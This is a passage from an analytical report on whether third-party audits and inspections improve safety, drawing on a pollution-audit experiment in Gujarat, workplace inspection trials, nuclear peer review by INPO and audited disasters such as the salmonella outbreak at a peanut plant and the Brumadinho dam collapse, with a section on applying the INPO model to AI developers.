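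Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, takes samples and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams must have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years. An audit firm may serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while economists estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

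The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random to be audited under new rules. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant could neither choose nor reward its auditor. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days later, to check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

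In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of the back-check readings

and averaged the errors for water and for air. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. For a common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the back-checks at plants without further treatment averaged 191 with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 29 at an average plant would have had an error of (29 − 191)/203, or about −0.8. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out, so the formula punished consistent understatement more reliably than carelessness.

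The usual system produced very poor information. The limit for particles in chimney smoke is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors hired by the plants reported 93 per cent of readings as legal. Back-checks at the same plants found 59 per cent of readings above the limit. The auditors placed 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the back-checks placed 19 per cent in that range.

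The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-checks did not. If the cluster had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning their emissions only as much as the law requires or the regulator setting a limit that most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have shown it too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a plausible number without measuring anything.

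Preparation by the plants explains little of the gap between the auditors' reports and the back-checks. Plants knew the date of the audit and might have cleaned up for the day, much as hospital staff seem to take more care in survey weeks. But plants under the new rules had the same warning, and their auditors' reports came much closer to the back-checks.

The figures for all pollutants, from the last season of the experiment, show how much the new rules changed.

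| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess in the auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the usual system, auditors reported at least 29 of every 44 illegal readings as legal, or about two-thirds. The Joint Commission missed a fairly similar share of failing hospitals in GAO's sample, 78 per cent, although the hospital figure depends more on judgement than a smoke reading does. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

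When an auditor under the usual system reported that a reading was legal, the chance that it really was legal was at most 66 per cent (56 divided by 85), compared with 56 per cent for a reading picked at random. Under the new rules, the chance was as high as 92 per cent. Both kinds of report had the same format and came from auditors with the same certification, so a reader could not have told from the documents which kind to believe.

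Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that, within the same firm, the share of readings reported as within the legal limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants the firm had been assigned to than at plants that had hired it. The new system therefore did not work just by attracting more honest firms. This is good evidence for the conflict-of-interest theory, but it doesn't show which remedy worked, because random assignment, the central pool, higher pay and the back-checks were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped in the treated plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but eligibility for the bonus was not randomly assigned among auditors.

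### Dirtier reports, cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the average difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings. They argued against the cap because those plants had long records of heavy pollution, and this argument seems reasonable.

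The proportion of readings within the legal limit was 2.7 percentage points higher under the new rules, a difference well within the range of chance. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained over the limit. A reduction of 0.30 standard deviations in the wastewater measure is about 60 milligrams per litre, which would take a plant from 300 to 240, still eight times the legal limit.

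Differences in penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where an inspector had found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Once auditors reported honestly, the worst polluters therefore had much more reason to clean up than the moderate ones. In an industry without a regulator to act on the audits, the same reform might make the reports more accurate without reducing emissions.

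The results have other limits. In both groups, roughly 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit report in a given year. The comparison plants that the engineers back-checked were not a random sample, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

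### Government inspectors and workplace injuries

Neither trial measured physical injuries. The best-known evidence on injuries comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. American safety inspectors normally arrive without warning and can impose penalties. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms.

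The inspected firms later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the others and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The reduction lasted for at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims rather than employers' mandatory logs, because inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, which raises the recorded count. The study found no sign that the inspected firms lost sales or jobs, although the estimate for sales was too imprecise to exclude a fall of 8 per cent.

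Levine overstated the strength of the study in his testimony when he compared it to a clinical trial in which the two groups differed only by the flip of a coin. A Department of Labor review of the article pointed out that the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but were not chosen, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited, and the comparison group may have included firms they had decided to skip. The review rated the evidence as moderate. Injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

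The same three researchers later studied a programme in which the federal safety agency, OSHA, used a proper lottery to decide which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, summarises it in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. The sample was 13,251 sites between 2001 and 2010, mostly factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes. Sites that the lottery picked had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the inspection year and the next three years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.07).

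The true effect of the inspections was probably somewhat larger than 3 per cent. Inspectors visited only about 80 per cent of the sites that the lottery picked, and they visited 24 per cent of the others within the following three years. If the effect came entirely from visits, dividing 3 per cent by the difference between those two rates gives a crude corrected estimate of about 5 per cent. The foundation warns that a correction is difficult because most inspections in the comparison group came later. The outcomes came from OSHA and other administrative records, so if inspections led employers to record injuries more fully, as Levine had warned they might, the true reduction would be larger.

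Even after that correction, the effect is about half the Californian estimate. The federal trial deserves more weight, because it had a real lottery and 16 times as many workplaces. A reduction of 3 to 5 per cent is small, but each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,000 per injury avoided. Both studies may also miss part of the benefit, because employers who fear an inspection may fix hazards before anyone visits.

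### How far the results carry

Pass rates were a poor guide to actual conditions in both KwaZulu-Natal and Gujarat. In KwaZulu-Natal, hospitals' compliance with the standards rose by 30 points, but little changed on the wards. In Gujarat, auditors working under the new rules reported far fewer readings within the legal limit, yet the plants they audited polluted less. Judged by the official figures alone, the hospital programme would have seemed worth expanding and the audit reform worth cancelling.

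The trials don't quite support the conclusion that inspection with penalties works and accreditation with coaching does not, because they took place in different countries and industries and measured different things. A trial of 20 hospitals would also have been too small to detect a 5 per cent improvement in care, about as large as the reduction in injuries from the federal inspections.

Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because engineers can sample the same outlet ten days after the auditor and should get roughly the same reading. Some safety checks can be repeated in this way, such as whether an alarm sounds or a sprinkler has water. For those, paying auditors independently and back-checking a fifth of their findings could work much as it did in Gujarat. But nobody can take a second reading of how well a control room would handle an emergency it has never faced. Lower pollution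 also does not imply fewer accidents, as the opposite results for emissions and accidents under Responsible Care showed.

None of the trials used catastrophes as an outcome, and no feasible trial could. Suppose a serious disaster happens once in 1,000 site-years and inspections prevent 4 per cent of disasters, matching the reduction in injuries that the federal trial found at inspected sites. Researchers would need about 9.6 million site-years in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The federal trial followed 13,251 sites for four years, about 53,000 site-years in total.

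The trials' results for everyday injuries would apply to disasters only if the two had the same causes. Sometimes they do, such as when a firm neglects all its maintenance. But an inspector who makes a factory fit a guard to a saw prevents lost fingers without making a corroded boiler any safer.

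## Peer visits between nuclear power operators

Because trials are ruled out, the case for peer review as a protection against disasters depends on the history of hazardous industries. Nuclear power probably has the most thorough peer visits of any industry. In the United States, about 20 evaluators spend two weeks at a plant watching its staff work, then grade the plant and report to the company's chief executive.

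### An industry afraid of its weakest member

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying strict federal rules. In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill presents this history as a model for oil companies in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report.

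The utilities acted largely out of self-interest. An accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, which is why Rees called the main study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The book draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling, and credits INPO with much of the change that followed. The utilities also hoped to head off tighter federal regulation, according to the Ohio broadcaster Ideastream Public Media (2002).

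The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. INPO is a non-profit company that spends about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies, so the reviewed organisations control the reviewer, much as health-care executives sit on the boards of hospital accreditors. Hospitals can switch accreditors, but INPO has no American rival. Every company with a licence to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always been a member.

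### Two weeks inside a plant

INPO evaluates each American plant about every two years, alternating between a full peer review and a smaller visit. The oil spill commission describes a full evaluation as five to six weeks of work: two weeks analysing data from the plant, two on site, one writing the report and possibly one going through the findings with INPO's president. About a third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other utilities who join for that visit only. A team of 20 would spend 40 person-weeks on site.

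Evaluators spend much of that time following jobs. Bradshaw's (2021) notice to union members describes a visit to the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, where 20 evaluators followed work by every group on the site. At the exit meeting they reported five strengths and two areas for improvement.

The team also watches operating crews respond to simulated emergencies. This lets it verify directly whether people can do what the procedure requires when things go wrong, which hospital surveyors mostly have to infer from plans and interviews. The method has limits, because the crew knows who is watching and a simulator can only reproduce accidents that somebody thought to program.

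INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 (the union notice describes a scale of 1 to 4, with 1 the best). Evaluators explain the result to the utility's chief executive in person, and often share hunches about problems that have not yet affected performance. Government inspectors would find it harder to share hunches because they have to tie each finding to a regulation.

A poor evaluation also raises a utility's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' collective insurer. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the utility's chief executive, then with its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO cannot close a plant, but it undertakes to make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal regulations that INPO finds and the utility has not already reported.

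Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders. INPO argues that plant staff would speak less frankly if they expected to read their remarks in a newspaper or hear them in court, and this is plausible. Because the reports are confidential, people living near a plant know that it belongs to INPO, as every plant does, but not whether it scored 1 or 4.

### Training that the regulator takes on trust

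INPO also evaluates utilities' training programmes for the people who operate and maintain their plants. A separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, decides whether to accredit each programme and renews accreditation every six years. It can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

The NRC issued its own training rule in 1993 and accepts that the board's standards satisfy it. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that the regulator had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak, to INPO". The arrangement resembles Medicare's deemed status for accredited hospitals. NRC staff may observe the board's sessions and can ask to join INPO's teams in the field, and former NRC executives take part in the board's work. The NRC also licenses reactor operators individually, which partly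 checks the results of training. However, INPO mentions nothing like Medicare's validation surveys in its account, so outsiders have no estimate of how often the board accredits a programme that an independent team would fail.

### Better plants and no comparison group

American plants have improved greatly since 1979. The median plant's capability factor, the share of its maximum output that it is able to produce, is above 93 per cent. INPO also reports that radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near their lowest levels ever. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. These findings are better evidence about reliability than about safety, although the two overlap.

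No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Roughly 90 to 100 reactors have run for most of the 45 years since then, for a total of more than 4,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the annual risk per reactor is about 3/4,000, or one meltdown in 1,300 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a meltdown about every 13 years. The record could therefore come from either a very safe industry or a moderately safe one that has been lucky.

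Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members, and much else changed at the same time. The federal government issued more rules after 1979 and enforced them more strictly. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify faults at particular plants. The NRC also has permanent inspectors at the plants.

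Federal law also gives operators a financial stake in each other's safety, as Reddy explains in an essay on insuring AI. Each operator must buy as much private insurance as the market offers. If an accident at any plant costs more than this insurance covers, all the operators must contribute. For instance, if the excess were $1 billion and 100 reactors shared it equally, operators would owe $10 million per reactor.

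Owners also had commercial reasons to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Devanney, a commentator, considers INPO far more effective than the NRC but attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to demand catching up with the industry's excess capacity.

People inside the industry also give credit to others besides INPO. Place says in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* that the utilities' own staff deserve most of it. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, lists the utilities, the NRC, INPO and the move to risk-based rules. INPO very probably helped, since Rees's interviews and the 1998 model both support this, but nobody can say how much.

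INPO could test whether its grades measure safety by checking whether plants that scored badly went on to have more safety incidents than plants that scored well. This would not need a comparison group. INPO already has the grades and collects the incident reports, and it could publish the result without naming any plant.

### Rust that people had seen at Davis-Besse

In early 2002 FirstEnergy inspected the steel lid, or head, of the reactor vessel at its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. According to the campaign group NIRS, acid had eaten a cavity through steel 6¾ inches thick. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the reactor. The NRC explains that heat and pressure can crack a reactor's metal parts. Water then seeps out through the cracks and evaporates, leaving behind acid that can corrode the steel.

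FirstEnergy's staff had seen the deposits. *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), the working notes of the NRC's investigators, records that several people helped to clean the head without raising concerns, and that a former vice-president did not think the acid on it was important. The plant's programme for controlling boric acid corrosion did not cover the head until May 2002, after the discovery. Nozzles had already cracked at Oconee, another plant of the same make, but managers at Davis-Besse were counting on another five years before it happened there.

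The regulator also had evidence of problems at the plant. In 2000, the NRC's resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor head, which is included in a 2004 GAO report on the case. Before the discovery, NRC staff had concluded that the plant probably had cracked nozzles and drafted an order to shut it down. According to NIRS, FirstEnergy resisted, and the NRC shelved the order and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

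INPO's role before 2002 is harder to establish because its plant reports are confidential. After the discovery, it sent its members a report that leaked to the *New York Times*. According to Ideastream, the report concluded that the plant had put production ahead of safety and that other plants might be doing the same. In 2003 INPO began sending specialists to plants across the industry to look for this kind of leak and corrosion. The peer system responded well to the near-disaster but had not prevented it. In *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC's task force blamed the regulator, the owner and the industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. Spreading such experience is one of INPO's main functions.

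Direct inspection failed partly because the regulator had accepted the industry's reasoning. In 1993 the industry judged this kind of corrosion unlikely, reasoning that staff would notice a leaking nozzle before the acid did much damage. The NRC agreed, as its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* acknowledges. That reasoning holds only if somebody examines the metal under the deposits. The resident inspector could walk around the plant every day without seeing that metal, because examining it required the company to shut down the reactor and clean the head.

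Suppose the company, the NRC and INPO would each miss such a problem 30 per cent of the time. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they miss it because they all believe leaks are easy to spot, the figure is close to 30 per cent, and adding another reviewer with the same belief would hardly lower it.

### A tsunami estimate that peer reviewers did not check

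Operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and INPO runs one of its four regional centres. TEPCO, which owns the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, had a good deal of experience with outside reviewers before the accident there in March 2011. Its later reform plan has a section on peer reviews by WANO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a Japanese industry body. The IAEA recalls that a mission it sent to Japan in 2007 commended the country for updating its legal and governmental framework for nuclear safety.

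In 2008, preliminary simulations suggested that TEPCO had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk. According to Carnegie Endowment (2012), the company did not follow up on the simulations and told the Japanese regulator about them only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. The regulator had never reviewed them. European operators had strengthened their plants after a 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France. TEPCO knew of this and, in Carnegie's judgement, could and should have done the same.

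WANO's reviewers assess how people run a plant. They read some high-level information about its design but do not evaluate the design, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Fukushima Daiichi could therefore have done well in a review of its maintenance, training and chemistry while its defences against the sea were too low.

WANO lists 12 reform projects that it started after the accident. They included work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, the basics of safe design and reviews of companies' head offices. WANO also raised the frequency of plant reviews to once every four years, with a follow-up after two. More frequent visits would probably not have helped at Fukushima, because the teams would still have reviewed operations and not how high a tsunami could be. Reviews of head offices are more likely to help, since shelving the simulations was a management decision. But the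 statement that WANO does not evaluate design dates from 2018, so the most important gap was still there seven years after the accident.

### Fewer federal inspections

On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted to reduce its inspections. The decision, savings from 2025 and proposed changes in security inspections together cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), puts the cut in security inspection alone at 50 per cent. The NRC's official reasons include the fleet's improved performance since 2000, better technology, an act of Congress and an executive order.

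The NRC has not formally handed these inspections to INPO, but its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may well be right, but INPO, unlike the NRC, cannot order a plant to shut down.

Every two years a team of inspectors has checked whether each plant finds and fixes its own problems, which Davis-Besse failed to do. NRC notes of a public meeting show that this inspection will move to a list of special and infrequent ones. Engineering inspections, by contrast, will take place every year instead of every four years. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will also stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' security. The plants will run the drills and the NRC will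 observe, much as Medicare moved from second inspections to watching the accreditors' surveyors.

INPO has also reduced some of its visits. Since 2021 the smaller visit between full peer reviews has had a basic team of four, and INPO adds people according to the plant's performance. Concentrating on weak plants is sensible if one knows which they are. INPO and the regulator are relying on much the same record of good performance, though INPO says that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry is finding it hard to halve the number of serious events from the 2021 level. If a plant with good scores starts to decline, both the regulator and the peers will have fewer people there to notice.

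### What made the pressure work, and whether AI developers could copy it

INPO attributes its success to six things: involvement by chief executives, a focus on nuclear safety, broad industry support, accountability, independence and confidentiality. James Ellis, its former head, gives a similar list in slides for a lecture at Stanford University. The lecture's title, recorded in CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, includes the questions of why the system works and "Why Can't It Be Replicated?"

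Conditions outside INPO seem at least as important. Operators share liability, and they expect the public to blame all of them for one company's accident. They run broadly similar reactors, and most have not competed directly for customers, so they lose little by showing each other their faults. They also know that the government could impose harsher oversight. Self-policing has a poor record without that threat. The oil spill commission cites a voluntary American programme that from 2004 left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission called it fundamentally flawed and shut it down four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the risk of their mortgage investments.

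New reactor companies are a test of how far peer pressure depends on these conditions. Camacho found that only one of the nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as this year, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Morris thinks that newcomers, who haven't yet seen any savings from fewer shutdowns, are more likely to regard INPO as red tape.

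*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) makes the case for applying the model to AI. It uses examples from nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies can do useful safety work by drawing on companies' own expertise and resources. AI developers have much of the relevant knowledge, and a government would struggle to hire enough people who have it. As in nuclear power, an accident at one developer could also damage the others.

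A Lawfare article on regulating AI notes that most leading developers belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but that it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. The article also argues that competition between developers is eroding safety. This competition is a serious objection to using INPO's method for AI, because the method requires companies to send their experts into each other's plants. A visiting engineer from a rival AI company would see unreleased models and training methods worth a great deal of money. Oil & Gas Journal raised the same worry about proprietary information when the spill commission proposed an INPO for oil drilling.

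Some of these obstacles look removable. Permanent staff with no ties to any developer could do the visits, though they would lose touch with current practice sooner than engineers on loan. A law could make membership compulsory, and the government could require AI developers to share liability as nuclear operators do, the part of the nuclear system that most interests Reddy. Confidentiality is a harder problem. INPO's members accept blunt criticism partly because outsiders never read it. A similar body for AI might help developers find their own faults, but customers and governments would learn only which companies had joined.

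## Disasters at organisations that had passed an audit

Outsiders rarely see audit reports, but after a disaster, courts, legislators and official inquiries can often obtain the report, or at least learn its conclusion, and compare it with what was physically wrong. Investigators have done this for a peanut factory, a clothing factory, a dam and a military aircraft, all of which had passed some kind of review in the few years before their disasters.

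### A peanut plant rated "superior"

In January 2009 American health officials traced a salmonella outbreak to a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Blakely, Georgia. The company sold peanut butter and paste to other food companies, including Kellogg. The outbreak killed nine people. A government doctor testified that there were 714 known illnesses and probably more than 20,000 in all, according to the federal appeal ruling in *United States of America versus Stewart Parnell* (Eleventh Circuit, 2018).

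AIB, a private audit firm, had inspected the plant in March 2008 and given it 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. In April a second firm, NSF, gave it 91 out of 100. Both scores come from Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009), which reports the AIB chief executive's defence of his firm. AIB had done a basic audit of good manufacturing practices, which cost about $1,000. According to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, it also sold a much more thorough audit for $20,000 to $30,000.

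The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, inspected the plant between 9 January and 5 February 2009. Its inspectors saw raw peanuts stored next to roasted ones, in containers that were hard to tell apart. The company relied on roasting to kill bacteria but had never established that its roaster did so at the temperature, volume and belt speed it used (FDA 2009). Staff had not dated any of the roaster's temperature charts for December or January. Floor swabs tested positive for salmonella in two places, one within three feet of finished products. Workers had also kept making paste on one production line for more than three months without cleaning it, although a laboratory had found salmonella in paste made there on 26 September.

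The company knew when its auditors were coming. A former manager told an Atlanta newspaper that staff thoroughly sanitised the plant only before the annual inspection, and that it was a mess again within a few weeks. Customers could have prevented this by requiring unannounced audits. According to Quality Assurance Magazine, if they demanded a minimum score without specifying whether visits should be announced, the company was free to ask for notice.

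The auditors did notice problems, so cleaning up does not fully explain the high scores. Both auditing firms recorded mould, poor maintenance, a lack of leadership in quality assurance and a risk of cross-contamination, and still awarded about 91 per cent. A buyer who checked only the score would have missed the warning in the findings.

Neither firm appears to have pressed the company on whether its roaster killed salmonella. Powell, Erdozain and colleagues (2013), in *Audits and inspections are never enough*, blame the auditor's lack of competence, repeating a newspaper report that he was an expert in fresh produce who did not know that peanuts could carry the bacteria. AIB's chief executive replied that he had 30 years in the food industry and extensive experience with peanuts. If AIB is right, a better-qualified auditor would not have solved the problem.

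### Negative tests for contaminated peanuts

The company's own laboratory results were the best evidence against it. Customers often required each batch, or lot, to come with a certificate of analysis confirming that a laboratory had found no dangerous bacteria. According to the Eleventh Circuit, Stewart Parnell, the company's president, had staff retest lots that were positive for salmonella until a test came back negative. Staff also shipped lots before the results arrived, and some after a confirmed positive. In June 2008 the plant's quality assurance director emailed a colleague about "a problem with the granulation line and salmonella at least every other week".

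A company can deceive auditors by retesting because bacteria are unevenly spread through dry food. Suppose that a sample from a contaminated lot has a 30 per cent chance of containing salmonella. A single test will then pass 70 per cent of contaminated lots. If the company tests up to two more samples after a positive and accepts any negative, it will pass 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. Every certificate will show a genuine negative result, and an auditor who compares the certificates with the laboratory's reports will find that they match. To detect the retesting, the auditor needs the full list of tests, including the positives.

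From September 2007 the company labelled samples from one lot with the numbers of future lots for Kellogg, so that it would have a clean result ready when it shipped them. Between January 2008 and January 2009, more than 60 per cent of the lots of paste for Kellogg had no microbiological test.

CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that Kellogg had relied on third-party audits, supplier certificates, some in-house testing and its own assessments of high-risk ingredients. The audits and certificates both depended on what the supplier chose to show, so Kellogg had fewer independent safeguards than this list suggests.

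Another buyer, Nestlé, sent its own auditors to Blakely in 2002. They found rodent droppings, insects, areas vulnerable to cross-contamination and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella. In 2006 they found similar problems at the same supplier's plant in Plainview, Texas, and Nestlé rejected the supplier. AIB rated the Texas plant "superior" in 2008, and investigators found salmonella there the following year (Medical Xpress, 2009).

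Conflict of interest probably contributed to the auditors' leniency, but independence alone would not have uncovered the contamination. Bart Stupak, who chaired the congressional investigation, blamed an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest" in letting a supplier hire its own auditor, and Nestlé's experience supports him. But inspectors from Georgia's agriculture department visited the Blakely plant twice in 2008 and found only minor or quickly corrected problems, although the company was not their client. Unlike the state inspectors, the FDA came after the outbreak, so it knew what to look for, and it had microbiologists, four weeks and the company's test results.

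A jury convicted Parnell of fraud and other crimes, and the judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. His brother Michael, who managed sales to Kellogg, received 20 years. Both lost a further appeal in 2025, according to *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers still in federal* (Food Safety News, 2025).

### A certificate three weeks before the fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. According to *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by the garment workers' campaign group Clean Clothes Campaign, RINA was accredited by a body related to Social Accountability International (SAI), which wrote the standard. RINA subcontracted the audit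 to a local company, RI&CA, which was not accredited and carried it out in June and July. The campaign says that nobody from RINA ever visited the factory.

A federal inquiry found that the building had no fire alarms. Two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, grids covered the windows, and an illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairways. A Karachi court decided in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. No auditor could have foreseen the arson, but the standard was supposed to ensure that workers could escape a fire, however it started.

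RINA (2018) defended its audit in a statement to a human rights organisation. It said that the factory complied with the standard at the time, and that photographs taken after the fire showed conditions very different from those its auditors had seen about two months earlier.

RINA's defence may well be true of the exits, since a manager can unlock a door for a visit and lock it again afterwards. One worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Survivors also said that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied about their working conditions. If these accounts are true, RINA's auditors may have reported accurately what they saw. But the defence also implies that the certificate gave buyers little information about an ordinary working day.

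The defence is weaker on the alarms and the mezzanine, because a factory can borrow extinguishers more easily than it can fake a building-wide alarm or hide a floor. If the mezzanine was already there in July, an auditor could have discovered that it was illegal by comparing the building with its approved plans. RINA won't release the audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders can't check whether its auditors saw the mezzanine or asked about the alarms.

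Police estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building, but the factory had registered only 268 employees with the social security institution. SA8000 is mainly a labour standard, so an auditor had good reason to compare the number of workers with the number registered. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes SA8000 certification as an audit of policies, procedures and documentation. Even a document review should have caught a discrepancy that large if the auditor had counted the workers instead of relying on the factory's own staff list.

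The factory's main known customer, the German discount retailer KiK, had arranged its own checks. KiK says in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm audited the factory four times "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011. KiK offered this as proof of diligence. The factory may have fixed its faults and then let them return, or it may have learned what auditors wanted to see after facing the same questions four times. Neither KiK nor its customers could tell which had happened.

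### A dam that passed against a lower limit

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people, many of them employees of the mine's owner, Vale. Engineers at the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification firm that Vale had hired, had the relevant measurements and still declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated the dam's factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0 a dam is on the point of failing. The main danger was liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. The engineers' figure for liquefaction was 1.09, while specialists whom Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3. At 1.09 the dam would fail if it lost about 8 per cent of its strength (1 − 1/1.09), compared with about 23 per cent at 1.3. The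 engineers argued that a lower limit was acceptable and signed the declaration that the dam was stable.

Brazilian investigators later obtained emails in which a TÜV SÜD engineer worried that the dam would not pass and expected Vale to press the firm to sign anyway. Vale had already replaced another firm, Tractebel, after it declined to declare the dam stable. TÜV SÜD denies that it is legally responsible for the collapse. Whatever the courts decide, the emails are unusually direct evidence of the pressure expected in theory when a client can take its business elsewhere.

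Even an observant visitor walking along the dam on the morning of 25 January would have seen nothing alarming. An expert panel engaged by Vale's lawyers reported in December 2019 that the waste was loose, saturated and brittle, and that the monitoring instruments had given no clear warning before the dam gave way. The auditors already had evidence of the danger in the dam's low factor of safety, but they had decided that a value that low was acceptable.

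### A safety case for an aircraft that everyone thought was safe

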